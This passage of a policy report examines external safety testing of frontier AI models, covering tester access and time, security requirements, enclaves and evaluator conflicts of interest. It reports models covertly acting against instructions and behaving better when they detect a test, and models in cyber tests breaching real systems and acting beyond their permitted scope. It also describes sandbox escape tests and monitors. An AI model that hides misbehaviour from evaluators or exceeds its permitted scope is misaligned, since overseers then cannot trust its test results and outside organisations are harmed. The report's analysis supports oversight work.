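| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings; examine the filters directly | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or cases where the release decision depends on the result |

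SecureBio had four days with Astra, well short of the time that even AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They had found no case in which a developer that keeps its model private gave outsiders the access to internal workings that AL3 requires, though some of the embedded assessments that began later in 2026 may change that.

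The proposed levels are less clear about time. Charnock and colleagues give AL1 evaluators at least 20 business days, but also say these evaluators lack the time to re-run tests or design their own. Elsewhere they argue that 20 days would allow both.

Better access can sometimes make up for a short testing period. An evaluator with AL2 access can see directly that a model gives a dangerous answer a probability of, say, 0.5%, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times and counting. This saves the most time when the answer is short. It helps less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because the evaluator still has to find out what those steps lead to.

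Evaluators can make less use of information when they have little time. An evaluator that receives thousands of pages of internal test results on Monday and has to finish on Thursday can't read most of them. A brief statement from the developer takes much less time to read. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once formally assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own results. This gave METR some protection against a serious mistake, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

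### Models that recognise a test

More time and more runs are of limited use if a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume that this always affects their results. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass 300 runs, or 3,000, and behave differently with customers. The upper limit on the failure rate given by the rule of three would then apply only to behaviour under test.

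The main evidence comes from experiments in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to change whether it treated its situation as a test. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator that can only send prompts and read answers can't run these experiments.

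Written reasoning can also fail to show that a model is aware of being tested. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model 6.5% of the time when the model had not mentioned a test, while the model mentioned one only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

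Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to read the model's full reasoning, train it further, use versions with fewer safeguards, and inspect its internal activity. If a developer has a tool that makes its model less aware of being tested, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have an equivalent. More generally, it proposes that they get the same kinds of access the developer used for its own tests, unless the developer can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

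Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models, so it would benefit from this access. The Mythos experiments are good enough to show that reading only a model's answers can give a misleading picture. They are weaker evidence of how much outsiders would add, because Anthropic's own staff ran them. Methods for reading a model's internal activity can also make mistakes, and an evaluator would need time to learn how well they work on each new model.

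Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem is today. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that the industry is losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Both could be right, because a model can behave better in tests without having such a goal. Its test results would still be too optimistic.

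### Access and assurance

Access levels describe only what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on the evaluator's conclusion. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 requires a better view of the model and a look at the whole company, which could involve governance records, interviews with staff, and information about how the company uses its computing power. An evaluator with AL3 access to a single model could still be unable to tell whether the developer protects it from theft or lets staff use it internally without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also want the leading companies to help run early trials of the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need.

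They also point out that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, do further reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and monitor the systems automatically in between.

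This approach would make the days before a launch less important. An auditor that already knew the company's systems and staff would spend less of a short window on setup and could keep working after release. The approach would also require a continuing relationship with the developer, which could make the auditor more reluctant to lose the work.

### The EU Code of Practice

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Developers can sign the Code to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The wording allows for exceptions, so a shorter test would not necessarily breach the Code.

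The Code is less definite about access. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three access levels, but accept that other readings are possible. They also have to infer some details. For monitoring after release, for instance, the Code asks developers to give outsiders the versions with the fewest safeguards, and they infer that outsiders should probably get those versions before release too.

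They use "best practice" to mean what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers may therefore be able to keep the standard low by offering outsiders less. The 20-day figure is harder to weaken this way because it doesn't depend on what other companies do.

It is also unclear how far the Code's most detailed terms protect external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues apply its appendix on access and time to them, but Apollo Research describes the same appendix as setting out adequate access for developers' in-house evaluators, including access to a model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal activity. On Apollo's reading, a developer could give its own staff much better access than it gives outsiders. Apollo's proposal for equal access would close that gap. Apollo wants governments to issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art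 access.

NPR reports that the AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators. A developer that doesn't want to give an evaluator 20 days may be able to choose a less demanding one.

### Why developers limit time and access

A longer test can delay a launch, which is expensive when competitors are about to release their own models. Developers also keep improving a model until shortly before release. An evaluator that starts 20 business days early may therefore test a version that differs substantially from the one customers get, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

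Evaluators can reduce this problem by building and debugging their tests on an early version of a model, then repeating the most important ones on the version that the developer plans to launch. Some evaluators already work with early versions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of one model on 22 September 2025, and SecureBio had two versions of GPT-5.5.

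Staff time is another constraint. The developer's engineers have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often when they are busiest with the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would leave less to negotiate, and a single contact person, who could handle most requests. They also think that developers with little time to spare could partly make up for this by giving evaluators deeper access or more information.

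Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Someone who can see the probabilities a model gives to words may be able to work out its size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that such concerns make many developers hesitant to give deep access. It adds that evaluators also have secrets to protect. For example, SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and forbids developers to train their models on any of them.

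Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can manage the risk with technical and legal controls. In any case, the risk is a better reason to limit the depth of access than its duration. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a model probably learns little more about the model's design in 20 days than in four, and the developer can cap the number of prompts.

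The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in outside evaluators at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which largely leaves these choices to its members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

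A staged release can give evaluators more time without holding a model back from everyone. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations, and SecureBio then tested its biological safeguards. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A developer that waits for such results before a public release can still improve the safeguards. But even a limited release gives some users access to the model before the tests are complete.

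Longer testing periods would also take more of evaluators' time. In a year of about 250 working days, a team could test 12 models if it spent 20 days on each, or about 60 if it spent four days on each. The 12 tests would be much more thorough, but specialists are scarce and developers release many models. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators at least 20 business days even for minor updates, and some of that time might be better spent on models much more capable than their predecessors.

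## Security requirements for outside testers

A leak can do more damage when an evaluator has deeper access, so developers want evidence that evaluators can keep a model secure before letting them inspect its internal workings or use a version without safeguards. Governments have begun to add their own conditions. Evaluators have to meet both sets of requirements as well as those in the contract, often within the same few weeks.

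RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to work out which security measures suit each kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including people from leading developers and evaluators. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The taskforce looked only at private evaluators and closed models, which outsiders can't download.

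Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access. They also recommend security screening and training for staff, multi-factor logins that expire automatically when the work ends, logs of testing sessions, and rules for storing the model's answers.

They found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access, so each developer can set its own terms. A general certificate such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, can show that an evaluator protects its computers and passwords. Each developer still has to decide whether that is enough for an unreleased model, so an evaluator with four clients may have the same office assessed four times. The joint standard that Hurel and colleagues propose would avoid much of this repetition. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme already vets people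 who want to use more permissive models, but it covers only cybersecurity.

### Which controls go with which access

The taskforce rated how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Hurel and colleagues list their controls by risk, so the table below links each kind of access to the controls for its high-rated risks. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a model was made to build a similar one, and "weaponisation" means using a model to cause real harm.

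| Access | Risks rated high | Main controls for those risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Jailbreaks | Time-limited testing; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; staff screening; session logs; data destruction |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation; jailbreaks; weaponisation; access that outlasts the work | Isolated retraining; vetting; access tiers based on clearance; expiring logins |
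| Training data | Reconstruction; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns; software that prevents data loss |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; security training; duty to report incidents |
| Connected tools and networks | Access that outlasts the work | Expiring logins; regular checks; a checklist for ending access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the work | Hardware security keys; minimum permissions; security assessment before access |

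Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access in this scheme, because someone could plant a fault that affects every later user. But the taskforce's list of controls has no entry for manipulation. The closest measure, retraining the model only in an isolated environment, is listed under jailbreaks, so a developer using the list as a checklist would get the least guidance on the riskiest kind of access.

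Some security controls can interfere with good testing. In distillation, an outsider copies part of a model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend limiting access to the model and reviewing patterns of queries. But an evaluator looking for rare failures also has to send hundreds of similar prompts, and an automatic limit could stop the testing too soon. The developer and evaluator can avoid this by agreeing on the volume of testing beforehand.

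Destroying data protects the developer's secrets, but evaluators may need old transcripts to correct a report or to answer a developer that disputes it.

The taskforce makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. Evaluators would avoid the most specialised engineering but would still have to pay for their share of the screening, training and record-keeping. Hurel and colleagues don't estimate what any of this costs.

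The evidence behind the ratings is uneven. Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples come from outside AI evaluation, such as stolen login tokens for a sales chatbot. The example closest to AI evaluation is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. That case supports strict rules for anyone who receives a copy of a model, but it is much less relevant to an evaluator that can only send prompts.

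### Tests that reached real systems

The taskforce concentrated on people who steal, misuse or accidentally expose a model. It recognised that a model can also misbehave on its own, but mostly set that problem aside. RUSI published the report in May 2026, and by August misbehaving models were the main reason for new security rules.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that it ran with Irregular. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed Hugging Face. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The two organisations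 that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the activity. Anthropic could review the test runs only because their records had been kept, and a strict duty to destroy data might have prevented that.

ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also operated the test environments behind incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. All of the incidents came from the same problem in a single test scenario, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Several developers rely on the same specialist firm, so one mistake by that firm can affect them all.

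The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. A well-funded government body can evidently have the same problem as a private company.

Such incidents are hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at 1 in 10,000, someone who read 300 randomly chosen runs would have about a 3% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic has acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. Automated monitoring is also difficult because most of what a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious. Irregular found that existing tools tend to flag legitimate parts of the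 exercise.

### New conditions for testers

Anthropic stopped the affected tests on 23 July, according to BTW Media, and paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It had resumed the evaluations by 31 August, so the pause may have lasted more than five weeks. The pause also took work away from evaluators uninvolved in the incidents.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out four main conditions:

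- By default, the model runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- The evaluator first has the model try to escape from the sandbox, offline and under close human supervision. It also confirms that the task is possible, because a model that faces an impossible task often looks for other routes.
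- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices. They add work, but much of that work is clearly useful. For example, checking that the sandbox was sealed should have revealed the open connection behind the July disclosures.

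The escape test is the most difficult step for evaluators with little time because they need access to the model to run it, whereas they can write their questions and set up the sandbox beforehand. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so an escape test that took a day would use at least a third of that time. Developers could compensate by adding a day or by providing an early version of the model for the security checks.

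The monitoring rule could help evaluators get better access, since they can't monitor a model's reasoning unless the developer lets them see it. The rule about prompts may have drawbacks, because a prompt that states the limits of an exercise makes it easier for a model to recognise a test and harder for evaluators to find out whether it would respect those limits without a reminder.

OpenAI also tightened its controls after tests of its Astra model. On 7 August, it announced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and more monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier evaluations.

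### How much isolation is practical?

On 13 October hundreds of scientists called for stricter isolation of AI models capable of cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want organisations that develop, deploy or test such models to "air-gap" them at first, isolating them from outside networks. An international body would then set standards for safely giving models more access.

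Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). Either diagnosis gives evaluators a reason to build better sandboxes.

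Isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so an offline test could underestimate what a model would help them do. Anthropic allows exceptions when a test needs the internet, and works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. That seems a sensible compromise, although it gives the developer a say over which realistic tests take place.

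A complete air gap would also be difficult for most outside testers. They reach a closed model through the developer's servers, so they need at least one connection, which Anthropic's rules permit. To remove that connection, the developer would have to give the evaluator a copy of the model or have the evaluator work on its premises. A copy is easier to steal, and an on-site evaluator depends more on the developer.

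The signatories also want organisations to report containment failures to the international body, which would eventually make them public. This would add to the reporting burden but could make evaluators more independent. Irregular says it timed its account to follow public comments from all the customers involved, out of respect for their processes. With a fixed deadline for reporting to an outside body, evaluators would no longer have to wait for their clients.

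### When a government decides who can test

Evaluators can usually improve their security to satisfy a developer, but in September 2026 the AI Security Institute faced a condition that better security would not have met. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico story covered in Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

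The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted American systems secured before developers shared the models with partners. There is some logic to this, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them. But the institute tests models under controlled conditions, so delaying its access protects American systems only if it might leak a model, misuse it, or lose control of it during a test. Loss of control was at least conceivable after the August incident.

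The institute did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint reports that Anthropic appeared to be following the White House's request, but Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed this. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

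On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its decision. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. But two days later Reuters wrote in its own words that the administration had lifted its "block". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

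The two reports were 17 days apart, which is longer than many evaluators get with a model before its release, so the institute could have missed an entire round of testing. Private evaluators may also be vulnerable to such decisions, and they have no minister to lobby for them. Bloomberg reports that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If a similar rule applied to testing, an international team would have to exclude some of its specialists.

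### Protecting the test from the developer

Evaluators also have to keep secrets from developers. If test questions are in a model's training data, the model can score well by repeating memorized answers. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. A developer who knows how an evaluator scores its tests could also improve a model's results without making the model safer.

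*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* puts the conflict in mathematical terms. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information that it needs from the other, with the subscripts *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

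An evaluator may need to examine internal workings that the developer wants to hide, while the developer wants to see the evaluator's prompts to check that nobody is copying the model. Giving the evaluator more access solves the first problem, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should see the prompts.

Test questions can leak without any misconduct, because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send them to the developer's servers, which can record them. This is one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and not on the version that the organisers keep entirely to themselves.

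The controls that protect the model can further expose an evaluator's tests to the developer. A developer that logs every session and reviews patterns of queries will see the whole test. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, as SecureBio's terms do, but an evaluator that can't inspect the training data has to trust the developer to comply. Embedded evaluators may be even more exposed if they keep their tests and notes on the developer's hardware.

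### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps code and data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to protect model weights from theft and accidental exposure. In principle, enclaves could also protect the evaluator's questions.

The developer would load the model into the enclave and the evaluator would load the test. The hardware would produce a signed record of the software it was running, which both sides could check before they released the keys to their data. The enclave would run the test and send out only the results both sides had agreed on. This would keep the developer from seeing the questions and the evaluator from copying the model.

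Such a record could also help show which model the evaluator tested. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* warns that a developer could submit one version for testing and release another. It suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. An enclave could tie the test results to that identifier, but the public would still need a way to confirm that customers were getting the same version.

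Enclaves work well for automated tests with fixed questions and simple scores. They are less useful when a biologist questions a model by hand and bases each question on the last answer, because the biologist has to see the answers and anything sensitive in them. Researchers who study a model's internal activity also need to explore, which is difficult if both sides must approve every kind of output in advance. And if the developer can veto outputs, it may be able to block the release of an unfavorable finding.

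Cybersecurity tests are a harder problem. The July disclosures showed that someone needs to watch what the model is doing, while an enclave is designed to stop people from watching. The two sides could put an automated monitor inside the enclave and agree on when it should stop the test and call a person. But Irregular says this kind of software struggles to distinguish a real attack from a simulated one. An enclave also doesn't stop a model from reaching the internet unless someone separately closes the connection.

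The hardware is also vulnerable. Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use, among the ways to steal a model from the computers that run it. They recommend enclaves but don't estimate their cost. The main costs are likely to be specialised hardware, engineers to adapt each model and test, and a security review that both sides trust. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data would reduce the need to trust the chip, but they are still far too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

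For now, evaluators can protect part of a test more cheaply by holding some questions back. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions and uses a fresh 100 for each major release. If a later model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. The questions would run out after five releases, so the evaluator would have to keep paying experts to write more.

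## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Evaluations cost money because specialists have to write new test questions and staff have to run the tests. In many industries, the audited company pays these costs, chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who carries out their embedded evaluations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, although they don't always pay for them.

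### What an unfavourable finding costs

An auditor that can lose a client has a reason to go easy on it. The expected cost of an unfavourable finding is

cost = *d* × *V*

where *d* is how much the finding reduces the auditor's chance of getting more work from the client, and *V* is the value of that work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator charges $300,000 to test a model and could earn another $3 million from the same developer over the next few years. If a harsh report cuts the chance of getting that work from 90% to 70%, it costs the evaluator an expected $600,000, or twice the fee for the current job.

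An evaluator's incentive to please whoever pays and chooses it can affect its report even if it never lies, because it has to make judgments such as whether a strange result deserves another week of testing and whether to mention it in the summary or on page 40. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically bias findings towards what managers want.

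An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, and a developer gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes. But the risk to its reputation only encourages an evaluator to be careful if outsiders eventually discover what it missed. Errors in an assessment of whether a model would sabotage its developer take much longer to discover than errors in a restaurant review.

### Access as a form of pay

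Evaluators that turn down a developer's money can still have a lot to lose. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR disclosed in a report quoted by NPR that free computing and its "work with nonpublic models" encourage a "cordial relationship with AI companies". In the formula, METR's *V* includes early access but no fees. That access probably also helps METR attract staff and donors.

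California legislator Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her that they are careful about what they say because they "want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and doesn't show how many evaluators feel this way or what they left out of their reports.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC. Even so, according to Reuters, METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

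The researchers were concerned partly for the public's sake, since everyone would learn less if developers stopped inviting investigators. When the researchers pushed back about gaps in the data, OpenAI eventually supplied more complete transcripts, and a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The researchers stood by their findings. Dependence on access seems to have affected the presentation of this report more than its conclusions, though outsiders have only the researchers' word for that.

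Anthropic's access tiers create a similar incentive. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to NDTV, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Starting a new evaluator with limited access is reasonable, but SecureBio can't be sure that a harsh review won't count against it when Anthropic decides whether to promote it. Anthropic could reduce this worry by publishing the criteria for promotion or letting someone else decide.

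The voluntary AEF-1 standard does little about this pressure, and Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it cannot address how hopes of future access influence current evaluations. A contract could do more. If a developer promised an evaluator access to its next five models regardless of what the evaluator wrote about the first, *d* would be close to zero until the contract neared its end.

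Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks. If that rule covered whole organisations instead of individual staff, a small evaluator could end up with a single client, which would make the problem worse.

### Who pays now

OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators, though some decline, and SecureBio sometimes asks developers to cover its costs. METR is funded by donations. Anthropic pays Faculty, part of Accenture, to work as an embedded evaluator.

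Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described that last arrangement on 18 September. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that either can work with others. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

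Accenture also makes money from Claude's success. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, that finding could hurt its parent company's sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation work didn't mention this possible conflict of interest.

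AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, on the day Anthropic announced the deal, signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter said embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small evaluator might not survive losing its main client. But the people who run Accenture's Claude practice still have a strong interest in what Faculty reports.

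Anthropic later set its own conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced the METR team in October. Evaluators must hold no equity in the company they evaluate and, according to Clubic, must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting these conditions than Faculty does, although it still depends on Anthropic for access.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. The same is true of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for the government. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees these inspectors as the model for embedded evaluation.

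OpenAI chose the four organisations it announced in November and agreed a subject with each. A six-person team from Apollo has four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developer. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But according to Boise State Public Radio, Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

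According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. When an evaluator's owners might one day sell it to the developer it evaluates, they have far more at stake than the next contract.

### Jobs, friends and donors

Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who is offered a job by the company he is assessing, at four times his salary plus equity. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check would miss pending offers, recent employment and past consulting. METR disclosed that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that METR shared a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

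A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Under its policy, METR tries to balance a person's skills against possible bias and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

Evaluators funded by donations can also face doubts about their independence. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given heavily to work on catastrophic AI risks. He also objects that AEF-1 lets donors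 keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

Donors' interests differ. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports, while one who has spent years warning about AI might prefer alarming ones. Readers need to know about both interests, and disclosing them takes little work. But an evaluator with many donors can keep working if it loses one, whereas losing a developer's cooperation is harder to work around when that developer alone controls access to the model.

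### The Gujarat trial

The strongest causal evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from audits of factory pollution in India. The state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into a group of 233 under new rules and a group of 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

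- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

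Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't simply come from hiring better auditors. Pollution from factories under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

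The trial can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. The reason may have been that factories could no longer drop them, that the fee finally covered the cost of measuring properly, or that a re-check by a technician might catch them. The accuracy bonus began a year later than the other changes, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because other things could also have changed. The researchers would have needed eight groups of factories, one for each combination of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, to separate those three effects fully.

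The trial doesn't support the claim that pooled payment alone makes auditors honest. The full package of reforms succeeded, but the central fund wasn't tested separately, so adopting only the fund might not produce the same result.

### How well the trial fits AI

The conflict of interest is the same in both settings, but in one respect it may be worse in AI. A Gujarat auditor that lost one factory as a client could approach many others, while an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so each can account for much of its *V*.

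Other differences make the reforms harder to copy. A technician can repeat a smoke measurement and expect roughly the same answer. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team needs the same version of the model, the same access and its own specialists, and two competent teams might still disagree about what the results mean. The easiest check would be to have someone else score a random sample of saved transcripts. That could catch careless or biased scoring, but it wouldn't reveal a failure to run the right test.

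Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, and these specialise. Assigning a biology team to test a model's hacking skills would remove the conflict of interest, but the test would lose most of its value. Assignment could work within a speciality that has at least three or four qualified evaluators.

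The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation either. Gujarat's old system was largely corrupt, which left a lot of room for improvement. No comparable corruption has come to light among frontier evaluators, and several have published findings that embarrassed the companies they evaluated. Better incentives might mainly change which tests evaluators choose and the tone of their reports, and those changes are harder to measure than a false pollution reading.

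The law required Gujarat's factories to be audited, and a regulator with the power to punish them read the results. But most frontier AI developers let evaluators in voluntarily, so they could refuse if a central body assigned one they disliked.

### Pooled and public funding

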